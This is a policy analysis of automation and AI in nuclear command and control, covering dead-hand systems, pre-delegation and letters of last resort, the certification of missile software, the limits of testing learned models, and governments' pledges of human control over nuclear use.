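The surveys also tested a threat meant to protect an invasion. Lowther and McGiffin propose automation to guarantee retaliation for an attack on the United States. Few people doubt that an American president would want to respond to such an attack, and evidence that automation helps an aggressor's threat does not show that it would add much to one that people already believe.

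Such threats had drawbacks for the country making them. In the first survey, explicit threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not significantly add to any of these reactions, possibly because they were already strong.

### Are insecure states the most tempted?

Horowitz and colleagues expect the states least sure of their second strike to take the greatest risks with automation. The Soviet Union fits this prediction fairly well, since it doubted its ability to retaliate and built Perimeter. But it appears to have rejected the version that needed no officers.

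The United States also feared losing command, but it responded with communication rockets, airborne command posts and pre-delegation, and left the launch decision to people. This fits the theory only if the United States counts as secure, and the theory is hard to test if the main evidence that a state felt secure is that it avoided risky automation. The two histories suggest that fear leads states to want some kind of backup, and that other factors, such as how much leaders trust their officers, help determine whether the backup is a person or a machine.

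Evidence from China partly supports the theory. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Chinese officials worry about failing to detect an attack meant to destroy their nuclear forces, and China is investing heavily in AI partly to help its troops recognise and respond to one sooner. Such systems could speed up a response without automating the launch decision.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, repeats the claim more cautiously, saying that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted by automation than the United States, but that the evidence is not yet available. Horowitz adds that autocrats may like automation because it leaves fewer soldiers who could disobey an order. But leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces want systems that work.

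If the theory is right, states can reduce the temptation to automate the launch decision by making their own forces harder to destroy. That would ease the fear of decapitation, but it would do less to dissuade a government that was losing a conventional war and wanted a more frightening threat, a motive Schwartz and Horowitz also describe.

### Human ways to survive a decapitation strike

Governments have found several ways to keep retaliation possible after an attack on their leaders without letting a machine decide.

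| Arrangement | Who decides after the attack | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-delegation | A commander with authority given in advance | The commander acts without good reason or on a mistaken belief |
| Surviving command posts | The president or a successor | Nobody with authority can reach a post |
| Letters of last resort | A submarine commander, following the prime minister's instructions | The commander wrongly concludes that the government is gone |
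| Automatic dead hand | A program, following choices made in advance | The program mistakes something else for an attack |

Pre-delegation, which US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan used, reduces the risk that no launch order arrives, because an attacker would have to kill or cut off every officer who held the authority. It also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Vipin Narang's warning that "rogue military officers could take matters into their own hands". An officer acting in good faith could also launch by mistake if a broken link or a false report made it seem that the conditions for launch had been met. Requiring several officers to agree would reduce both risks, but an attack might not leave several alive and in contact.

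Surviving command posts involve less risk of unauthorized use because they preserve the normal chain of command. The United States already has airborne posts, and O'Brien would also restore mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One, which would give a president more hours in the air to decide. But a post without a president or successor has nobody to give the order, and after a surprise attack on Washington it might be hard to establish who the successor was.

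In Britain, a new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, who is to open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter may order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the commander. Like the menu of responses that Lowther and McGiffin propose, it is a decision made in peacetime, without knowing what the war would be like. But a submarine that an enemy cannot find does not need to fire within minutes, so its commander can wait and keep listening for signs that the government has survived.

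The letters are secret, so an enemy cannot rule out retaliation even if the prime minister has forbidden it. O'Brien suggests that the United States could send its submarines to sea with such letters. This would work only if American crews, like British ones, carried everything they needed to fire. That would make an unauthorized launch easier throughout peacetime to cover the one case in which every successor was dead.

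## Where is AI entering nuclear command, and how is its software checked?

Nobody outside government can confirm that any country uses machine learning in the steps between a warning of nuclear attack and a launch. The United States is developing it for related tasks outside those steps, such as sorting sensor data and defending networks, and its officers have proposed further uses. The Air Force strictly checks the software that aims its missiles. But its method relies on examiners working out what a program will do, which is much harder when the program has learned its rules from data.

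### What is fielded, tested or only proposed?

The most systematic count of automation and AI in nuclear programmes is six years old. Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, a study for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reviewed public documents, mainly budget requests, on 46 US programmes. They found that 41 would add digital components and 11 would add automation or machine learning. One of the 11 would add a switch that moves Minuteman sites to backup power automatically, so fewer than 11 involved learned models. The count omits many command and communications systems because the budget did not list them as separate programmes.

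Nuclear uses of AI do not seem to be a Pentagon priority. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that these uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. They added that nuclear work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

Most other recent evidence comes from officers' speeches and analysts' surveys. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers, and Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026) reviews US projects that might be relevant to nuclear command.

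| Use | What the software does or would do | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor data | Separate missiles from debris, reflections and other false tracks | Tested in missile defence (Hays); in development for early warning (Dumbacher and Stoutland; Agahi) |
| Combining intelligence | Find links between satellite, radar and other data that analysts might miss | Proposed (Agahi) |
| Routing messages | Pick the fastest and safest path through a damaged network | Proposed (TWZ) |
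| Cyber defence | Find weak points and recognise attacks | In development (Dumbacher and Stoutland; Scharre and Depp) |
| Maintenance | Predict which parts will fail | Proposed for nuclear command (TWZ) |
| Planning | Help staff draft and compare options | Older automation fielded (Dumbacher and Stoutland); AI tools in development (TWZ) |

The only entry already in use is Strategic Command's planning network, which has long used conventional automation to prepare and display strike plans. A budget line for the network is weak evidence of a working system. For example, the government issued an early contract notice for an automated suite to draft "courses of action", but Dumbacher and Stoutland found that it had never awarded the contracts.

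Outside nuclear command, AI has its best record in maintenance. The same study reports that the Navy cut repair times for its F/A-18 fighters by 45 percent by using sensor data to order replacement parts before a failure.

AI could also reach nuclear command through equipment shared with conventional forces. Nearly half of the 46 programmes would support both nuclear and conventional weapons. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called nuclear command and the planned network for conventional forces "intertwined". According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command. A shared warning or intelligence system could bring AI close to those points without such a decision.

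There is even less evidence about Russia and China. Hays expects both to build increasingly sophisticated AI into their command systems but names no system in service. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that people must control nuclear weapons, but that does not show what software informs those people. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that no nation is publicly known to use AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command.

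### How can a tool shape a decision without making it?

Software that prepares options for a president also filters out others. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said in November 2024 that he would like to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. At that speed, a planning tool would probably have to discard most possibilities before anyone examined them.

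Suppose the tool generates 200 plans and shows the top three. All three may be large strikes if it ranks plans by expected damage to the target, or small ones if it ranks them by fewest expected civilian deaths. The president still decides, but the ranking rule has already eliminated the other 197 plans. A staff officer who drafts three plans by hand also leaves out options, but the president can ask that officer why. If the tool learned its ranking from examples, there may be no stated rule to explain.

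Warning software can have a similar effect. Agahi describes how Northrop Grumman's program for reducing false missile tracks uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Whoever configures such a program has to choose the level of confidence required to dismiss a track. Lowering that level removes more false alarms but makes it more likely that a real missile disappears from the display. Operators could check the dismissed tracks on a second screen, but they would need a reason to look. Hays rates automated sorting of information in command centres as a medium risk because it "reshapes how leaders see the battlespace".

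Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told the 2025 panel that AI should choose the path an order takes from the leadership to the forces. A bad choice would mainly threaten positive control, because crews judge a message by its contents, not the link that delivered it. Conference calls are more vulnerable to bad routing. Hays warns that automatic rerouting could leave out key people and so unintentionally shift authority to others. Blair reported that even without such software, calls in exercises and real incidents often failed to reach advisers.

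Neuman said that people must stay in the loop because AI is only as good as its data. But he also said that a human operator could not tell which of the many available paths an enemy had compromised. If so, the operator could check whether the message arrived intact but could not check the choice of path.

Lin describes an extreme case in which software handles everything from the sensors to a confident recommendation, and a national leader then says yes or no. A human is in the loop, but the leader has no evidence from outside the machine, which any real check requires.

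Lin also argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the November 1979 false alarm for a real attack. That would have depended on the data it received. Software that received only NORAD's processed picture could not have detected the error. If it had also received the direct sensor data, which showed no launches, it might have detected the mismatch that led officers to dismiss the alarm in about six minutes.

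### Where should the limits be?

Lin and Hays both support limited uses of AI but oppose letting it decide whether to launch. Lin lists six conditions that make a use less risky and suggests that policymakers count how many a proposal meets. The table applies the conditions to three of the uses above.

| Lin's condition | Predicting part failures | Filtering missile tracks | Suggesting options in a crisis |
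|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Very little | Very little |
| There is a clear right answer to test against | Yes | For known launches, but not for a surprise attack | No |
| Work can continue without the tool | Yes | If operators keep the unfiltered data | If staff can still plan without it |
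| Something else can limit the damage | Yes, spare parts and backups | If a second sensor is independent | If nobody has to act at once |

Maintenance comes out as the safest use and crisis advice as the riskiest, which matches common sense. The count is only a rough guide. Lin acknowledges that the conditions have no common scale, and a tool that met five of them could still be a bad idea if it failed the remaining one because a mistake might start a war. Several answers also depend on the system in which the tool is used. Filtering tracks is much safer in a country that would wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating than in one that might launch on warning. Lin accepts this and notes that a country without vulnerable silo missiles would have less to fear from a faulty warning.

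Some uses of AI could strengthen negative control. Lin suggests software that continuously reviews records on people with access to nuclear weapons and flags possible problems for a human to examine. The software would support screening that the armed services already do, and someone flagged by mistake would lose time and perhaps be temporarily removed from their duties.

Hays puts more emphasis on the danger of speed. He wants designers to favour systems that keep working when damaged over systems that react quickly, and displays that set out trade-offs over those that offer a yes-or-no choice. He observes that the coded locks on weapons deliberately slow things down, and that a tool built for speed might undo this. Neuman, by contrast, called speed "probably the most critical thing" AI could offer. Both can be right about different steps, because delivering an order faster leaves more time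 to think, while producing an assessment faster may only bring forward the moment when a leader feels obliged to act.

Sceptics think this debate is too narrow. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, Daniel Boguslaw's June 2026 article in The New Republic, concentrates on "left of launch" operations, which aim to use sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. Boguslaw argues that AI is entering the systems that predict launches and select targets, and that this could lead to war even if a person approves every step. The article is openly hostile to the technology and draws heavily on conventional operations in Iran, so it is weak evidence of what the Pentagon has built for nuclear war. The mechanism is still plausible, because a government that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has a reason to fire them early, whether or not its enemy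 keeps AI out of nuclear command.

Lin also argues that if AI and better sensors could find submarines at sea, the most secure part of a nuclear force would become vulnerable and a first strike more tempting. Restrictions on software inside a country's own command system would not prevent that.

### How the Air Force checks missile software

The Air Force requires nuclear certification for any software that commands, controls, targets or retargets its land-based missiles, including programs for the REACT consoles. Air Force Global Strike Command set out the current procedure in April 2026:

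1. While the developer writes the program, an independent contractor carries out a "nuclear safety cross-check analysis". Its single objective is to ensure that the program cannot contribute to a nuclear safety violation. Violations include an unauthorized or accidental launch, a weapon landing outside the boundary of its planned target, and a false display that weakens control of the weapons.
2. The Air Force Safety Center reviews the contractor's report and decides whether the design meets the criteria for use with nuclear weapons.
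3. After a "bit-for-bit comparison" of the software, the government places it under two-person control. Nobody may handle it alone from then until the Air Force decertifies or destroys it.
4. Testers run the program in realistic conditions at a base in California or Utah.
5. Global Strike Command examines all the results, certifies the program and orders its deployment. Each missile base compares the version it receives with an official register before using it.

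If a base loads the wrong software version, it must load the right one and report the incident. It may also have to take the affected missile off alert during the investigation. A program that fails the safety review goes back to the developer, and the Air Force must budget time and money for another cross-check. The Air Force can field a program with a known flaw only if the flaw doesn't affect nuclear safety and the safety offices agree.

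In these checks, the people who look for faults in a program are separate from the people who write it, much as a second launch crew is separate from the first. The checks cannot establish that the program's inputs, such as the target coordinates, are right.

The procedure also includes a method that may be useful for AI. Some programs that assemble missile databases have no nuclear certification, but a certified program verifies their output. The Air Force can accept less assurance about the process that produced the data because it has a trusted way to test the result.

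### Why do these checks fit learned models badly?

Several of the checks would work as well for a learned model as for any other program. A finished model is a computer file, so the Air Force could keep it under two-person control, compare copies bit for bit and stop anyone from changing it. But identical copies have the same faults, so comparing them doesn't show how the model will behave.

The cross-check analysis is the main difficulty for a learned model. An examiner can, at least in principle, follow a conventional program from input to output and look for a path that leads to a violation, but a learned model has no such written path. Lin explains that a model stores what it has learned in a vast number of numerical parameters, which people generally cannot turn back into rules they understand. Large conventional programs are also too complicated to examine completely, so the difference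 is one of degree, though a large one. The Air Force's instruction includes no separate procedure for machine learning.

Without a readable program, examiners have to rely much more on testing, which provides limited assurance about rare failures. Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. The highest failure rate p that is still consistent with this result, at 95 percent confidence, is given by

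(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 perfect tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million perfect tests.

Even then, the result would hold only if the tests resembled real use, and engineers have no data from a surprise nuclear attack. The formula also assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to fool the model, but an enemy would choose those likely to do so. Hays therefore calls for exercises in which a team plays the attacker, and for continuous monitoring after deployment. These would find more faults than routine tests, but they cannot show that no others remain.

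Updates also make AI models harder to check. When programmers correct a conventional program, examiners can concentrate on the changed lines and whatever depends on them. Retraining a model may change parameters throughout, so good results from the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Freezing a warning model would avoid this problem, but the model would gradually become outdated as other countries built new missiles.

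Dumbacher and Stoutland recommended that digital systems have testing procedures tailored to them before they enter the nuclear force. One option is to extend the Air Force's arrangement for databases, so that a learned model proposes an answer and a certified conventional program verifies it. This could work for a missile's flight path, because a program can simulate the flight and calculate where the warhead would land. It would work much less well for a warning of attack, because no conventional program can supply the right answer about whether a launch is a threat. Agahi argues that this judgment, unlike detecting the launch, requires knowledge of the political and military situation.

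### Do orders reach the crews, and do the crews carry them out?

Certification covers individual programs, but Strategic Command also measures how well the whole chain from order to launch works. Under the 2020 instruction that the Nautilus Institute analysed, each armed service estimates how likely crews are to receive a valid order and carry it out in time. The estimate covers every step from the transmission of the message to the release of the weapon. Where feasible, a missile test flight should begin with a practice message to test the communications and the crew along with the missile.

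The instruction also sets standards for particular radio links. For the system that lets officers in an aircraft launch Minuteman missiles, a connection rate of 99 percent over a year is satisfactory and anything below 96 percent is unacceptable, but the actual results are secret.

The Nautilus Institute found that planners leave out the probability that a crew will receive an order and act on it when they calculate damage expectancy, the chance that a weapon will destroy its target. The calculation assumes that a valid order has arrived and that the crew has acted on it. In the institute's hypothetical example, a missile is 90 percent reliable and its crew has an 85 percent chance of receiving the order and acting on it, so the combined figure is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 percent. The same 85 percent would reduce the damage expectancy of the missile in the earlier example from about 65 percent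 to about 55 percent.

Keeping the two figures separate is reasonable if planners want to know whether a weapon or a communications link needs attention, and according to the instruction, the crew figure is used to find deficiencies and trends. The separation becomes misleading if a commander mistakes damage expectancy for the chance that an order will succeed. The Nautilus analysis suggests that such overconfidence could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. That is possible, but the instruction provides no evidence that it has happened.

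Multiplying the figures together would not solve the problem either. The analysis cites Ashton Carter, later a secretary of defense, who argued in 1987 that no single number can describe communications during a nuclear attack. Links would fail, recover and fail again as explosions disturbed the atmosphere and generators ran out of fuel. A peacetime success rate of 99 percent is a poor guide to how links would perform in those conditions, so including it might only make the final figure look more complete than it is.

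Both measures concern positive control, and neither estimates how likely the system is to send an unauthorized order or to lead a president to give an order based on false information. AI could affect both risks. The Nautilus Institute lists measurements that the 2020 instruction lacks, including rates of false alarms and missed detections, resistance to deliberate deception, and the time people take to respond to the software. Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since then.

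Officers had trouble understanding the system long before anyone proposed adding AI. In 2019 Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months. He said he could not effectively explain why the system worked so well, because engineers had built it 50 years earlier through "different kind of pathways".

### Reviewing the whole system

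A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to minimize the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that account for AI. Its author, Isabelle Williams, argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.

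Williams writes that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise. This is largely compatible with Scharre and Depp's judgment three months earlier, though it sounds more urgent. Williams includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations and the wider information available to leaders, and takes examples from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, while Scharre and Depp were asked what the Pentagon was making a priority.

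The wider definition is useful for a review because the Air Force's procedure for missile software does not cover some software that could influence a nuclear decision. For example, a program that summarises intelligence does not command, control, target or retarget a missile, but officers in a warning conference might conclude from its summary that an attack was likely, and then read an ambiguous radar signal differently. A review that began with the decision and traced every source of information behind it would be more likely to find such a program.

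Reviewers would need to understand both nuclear operations and AI models, which is an unusual combination. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials do not understand the models. Because commercial companies do most of the development, a government might need their cooperation to learn how a model was trained or what an update had changed.

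When a model cannot be tested, reviewers can still recommend keeping it away from decisions that depend on it being right. They could also require an independent source of information beside each automated one, and rehearsals in which staff work with the software switched off. Other countries would still have to take the results largely on trust, because publishing a full list of weaknesses in a command system would help anyone who wanted to attack it.

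## What have governments promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons or over the decision to use them. A July 2026 fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, collects statements from Britain, China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, and lists none from Israel or North Korea. No treaty contains this promise. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, a November 2026 paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, noted that governments had still not formally committed to renouncing AI that launches nuclear weapons.

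The United States, Britain and France have promised human involvement in informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use, while the United States and China together promised human control only over the decision itself.

### The wording and its legal force

| Who and when | Main wording | Type of text |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National defence AI strategy |
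| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper for a treaty conference |
| US, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | Nuclear policy review |
| US and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same sentence in each government's summary of a meeting |
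| US Congress, 2024 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of presidential decisions | Statement of policy in a defence act |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Government white paper |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Speech to a disarmament conference |
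| US, May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for "informing and executing" such decisions | National report to a treaty conference |
| Russia, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | National report to the same conference |

Only the congressional text is law, and in it Congress declared a policy about what AI "should not" do, which is weaker than banning a system. Governments can change the other texts by issuing new ones. Pakistan's statement is weaker still as a promise about its own weapons, because Pakistan supported the principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. But Pakistan, like the United States, Britain and France, also endorsed the outcome of a 2024 military AI summit in Seoul, which repeats the August 2022 wording almost exactly.

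The United States included a statement on human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. A US commission on AI had recommended in 2021 that nuclear powers affirm that only people can authorize nuclear use. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official, recalled suggesting a similar statement at the White House that year. He said defence officials thought it was "weird" and asked why anyone would do such a thing. McGuire thinks the statement got into the review partly because those officials had more important concerns.

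It then took about two years to get a shorter version from China. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, considers the matching sentences of 2024 a success but told ChinaTalk, "I wouldn't call it an agreement".

The Trump administration kept the US policy in 2026 but changed its wording. The 2022 sentence applied to "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision, and the 2026 report omits those four words. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation, which is probably what officials intended. Read literally, however, the older sentence requires a person at every critical step, while the newer one might require only one person somewhere in the process.

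Some governments have also issued texts that address AI or nuclear weapons but not both. Shanahan points out that the joint paper of August 2022 does not mention AI. A draft of the US declaration on the responsible military use of AI included the same sentence on human control, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

### Votes at the United Nations

The broadest text comes from countries without nuclear weapons. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, demands "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not they contain AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain how they carry out those policies. Although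 it uses the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding.

A committee of the Assembly approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

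Six of those nine governments had already made statements in favour of human control, and Assembly members had quoted the British, French, American and Chinese ones in the resolution's introduction. Their stated objections were mostly about other matters. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for command systems. Pakistan thought it covered too few of the risks and overlooked differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose.

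RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers also wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour. That seems likely, because the resolution goes further than their own promises. It covers whole systems instead of critical actions, and it calls on governments to tell others how they apply the rule.

The United States has become warier of such texts in general. In 2024 it supported a broader resolution on military AI, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, which the committee approved by 166 votes to 5. Klare quotes the US delegation's warning that the text could lead to a "global governance regime" for AI.

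The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five nuclear powers accept a duty to pursue disarmament and most other countries forgo nuclear weapons, was another chance for a joint commitment. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks, but on 22 May the conference president announced that they could not agree on the eight-page draft outcome (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The American and Russian statements on human control in the table therefore remain separate national reports.

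### Do the promises cover more than the launch decision?

The US-China sentence covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A machine could still detect the attack, draft the options and, once a person has decided, transmit the order. India's phrase, "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", could cover more, because choosing a target is also a decision about a nuclear weapon.

The American, British and French texts use the words "informing" and "executing", which extend the promise of human control to steps before and after the decision itself. Warning data and advice inform a decision, and transmitting an order helps to execute it. Retargeting counts as "executing" if it follows a launch order. It is harder to classify when crews load new targets in peacetime, before there is any decision to execute.

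A government can promise to keep a person involved and still use AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). McGuire told ChinaTalk that people who summarize the policy as "no AI in NC3" are "profoundly wrong", and that AI should be used throughout warning and detection. In McGuire's view, the limit concerns the decision to use the weapons. The published sentence is broader because it also requires a human in the loop for critical actions that inform that decision.

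That person's duties are undefined. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" covers weapons that need an operator to select specific targets and authorize an attack on them. It does not easily fit a warning screen, which does not attack targets. Russia has opposed using "meaningful human control" and similar phrases in international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection is correct, though it may also be convenient for Russia. The Arms Control Association finds that the nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions.

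The 2022 US sentence also refers to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers decisions made in between. McGuire expects that once nuclear weapons were in use, AI would make many decisions, possibly including further nuclear strikes, "but not the initial one". Vaddi describes a future in which a president approves one option and autonomous systems then attack its targets without further approval. The United States has no such nuclear delivery systems, but it is unclear whether the promise would rule them out.

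### Four cases

Applying the promises to four systems shows how much depends on these undefined terms. This tests the wording, not whether any government has broken its word, since ERCS closed in 1991 and Perimeter was never subject to American policy. "Met" means a person does what the wording requires, "open" means the answer depends on an undefined term, and "not covered" means the wording does not apply to the machine's task.

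| Promise | REACT: crews load targets that planners chose | ERCS: a rocket repeats a recorded order | Perimeter, semi-automatic: bunker officers act if leaders are cut off | AI that ranks strike options for a president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review and joint paper, 2022 | Met | Met for starting a strike; **open** for stopping one | **Open** | Covered, but **open** what the person must do |
| US report, 2026 | Met | Met for starting a strike; **open** for stopping one | **Open** | **Open**: one person anywhere may be enough |
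| US-China statement, 2024 | Not covered | Met | Met if the officers could refuse; otherwise **open** | Met by the president's choice; ranking not covered |
| US law, 2024 (human-action principle) | Met | Met | **Open** | Not covered |
| Russian report, 2026 | Met | Met | **Open** | **Open** |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Met | **Open**: nobody could stop the broadcast | **Open** | **Open**: depends on what counts as part of the system and as oversight |

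REACT most easily meets governments' promises of human control because people choose the targets, order the change and turn the keys. Even REACT might not meet a stricter definition that required a person to understand each critical step, because the officers cannot check the numbers used to steer the missile, but no government appears to have meant control in that sense.

The word "terminate" makes it unclear whether ERCS met the promise. Nobody could have stopped the rocket from repeating an order the president had since cancelled, but a person could still have sent the cancellation by other links. The answer depends on whether control includes being able to stop the machine.

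Whether Perimeter meets these commitments depends on which human must have control. The US-China sentence does not specify one, so a duty officer in a bunker would be enough if that officer could refuse. The US texts of 2022 and 2026 refer to the president's decisions, and it is unclear whether authority that a leader grants before dying counts as such a decision. Russia's report adds "strict oversight" by the country's highest leaders, who under Perimeter would act only in advance. The same report describes Russia's approach as "an immutable constant". Russia probably still uses Perimeter, so its officials presumably consider the system compatible with that approach.

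Britain has promised "human political control" at all times, but the prime minister's letter of last resort may leave a submarine commander to decide whether to retaliate. It is debatable whether a commander's decision would count as political control, even though a human would be making it.

The texts differ most on AI that ranks options. If software discards most of the plans and the president picks one of the rest, that meets the US-China promise. The 2022 US wording also requires a person in the loop while the software informs the president. That person might be a planner who reviews the discarded plans, or only an officer who types in the request and passes on the result.

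None of the promises specifies when a person must decide. Advocates of an American dead hand argue that a president who chooses the responses in peacetime keeps authority over them, even if a machine later selects one and launches the weapons. Most readers would think such a machine breaks every promise in the table, but a government that wanted one could use this argument to claim otherwise. A clause requiring a person to decide after the warning arrives would rule out that claim.

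### Is an imprecise promise worth having?

Supporters value the promises mainly because rival governments were able to agree on them. McGuire notes that China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy. Scharre and Depp call the Chinese statement a "valuable first step" but say much work remains. Shanahan says that without agreements or norms, a state is more likely to put AI directly into its command system, and that even appearing to do so could alarm its rivals.

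A public promise of human control has some effect inside a government. An officer can cite it when objecting to a proposed system, and a leader who wanted to threaten automatic retaliation would first have to abandon it or explain it away. Even an imperfectly worded promise can have these effects, but nobody has shown how strong they are.

Critics reply that the promises rule out something governments did not want to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to let a machine decide on a launch, and that the greater danger is AI making humans more likely to choose war. An article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking control of the weapons "does little" about the real risks of an unintended launch. The puzzled reaction to McGuire's suggestion in 2021 supports the critics' view, since officials saw no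 drawback in promising to avoid something they thought absurd.

The promises do rule out something that some people have wanted. Soviet engineers designed a trigger that needed no officers, two American specialists have proposed an automatic launch mode, and insecure states may find automatic launch more attractive than the United States does. Governments that are confident they could retaliate give up little by making these promises, which would matter most for governments without that confidence. North Korea, one of the states more likely to adopt automatic launch, has made no such promise.

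The stronger criticism is that AI can influence the person who decides. Shanahan, a retired general, argues in *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) that the most serious risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", not from direct authority over the weapons. The false intelligence report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship is a non-nuclear example, if CNN's sources are right. People made the decisions, but the report came from an analyst who had used AI. Keating cites the case to show that keeping a human in the loop does not remove the danger.

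In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped analyse large amounts of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the statement and calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". The 2022 US promise covers some of this work, because analysis can inform a nuclear decision, but the joint US-China statement covers none of it.

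### Could anyone check?

Countries may have "no means of verification" that others keep their nuclear weapons under human control, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. Vaddi says each military closely guards how it is integrating AI.

Promises of human control are hard to verify, as the 1994 detargeting pledges were. Inspectors can count warheads removed from missiles, but an automatic mode may be a few lines of software that look like any other, and technicians could install it after the inspectors left. Even with help from insiders, it is hard to establish whether a system has such a mode, as the conflicting testimony about Perimeter shows.

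A perfect inspection of the equipment might show that nothing launches until someone presses a button, but it would not show whether that person has independent information or habitually accepts the software's advice. Inspectors would have to watch rehearsals to learn that, and doing so would also show them how to disrupt the command system.

Without verification, the promises are weak as arms control, in which each side gives something up because it can see that the other has done so. They are more useful as safety measures. A government that keeps a person between warning and launch reduces its own risk of starting a war by mistake, even if its rival does not do the same. It therefore has a reason to keep the promise without verification, unless it fears losing its ability to retaliate more than it fears an accident.

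### Turning the promise into rules

Recent proposals try to specify what a person has to control. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, November 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements should turn the broad political principle of human control into operational safeguards.

Kimball, who directs the association, had suggested several such safeguards in July. AI used for early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. Other barriers in the command system, which Kimball calls "firebreaks", would block any step towards nuclear use that a human had not approved. Governments would not use AI to select targets for war plans, or to choose new ones once a nuclear war had begun. They would also regularly tell a standing group of experts what AI their command systems use and how they limit its risks.

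The ban on AI target selection would probably rule out software that ranks strike options by their targets but allow REACT, because its conventional software aims missiles at targets that people chose. The physical separation would prevent AI from triggering a launch. It would have less effect on Perimeter, whose sensors long predate modern AI and whose officers must already act on a warning before the rockets launch. Kimball would address that kind of danger by moving countries away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would be much harder to negotiate.

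Shanahan proposes two measures that the United States could take without a foreign partner. US leaders should require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and have experts trace how AI in conventional and intelligence systems could affect a nuclear decision. Disclosure would not make an assessment correct, but it would let a president or commander see which parts need checking against another source, provided that analysts know where their information came from and someone has time to check.

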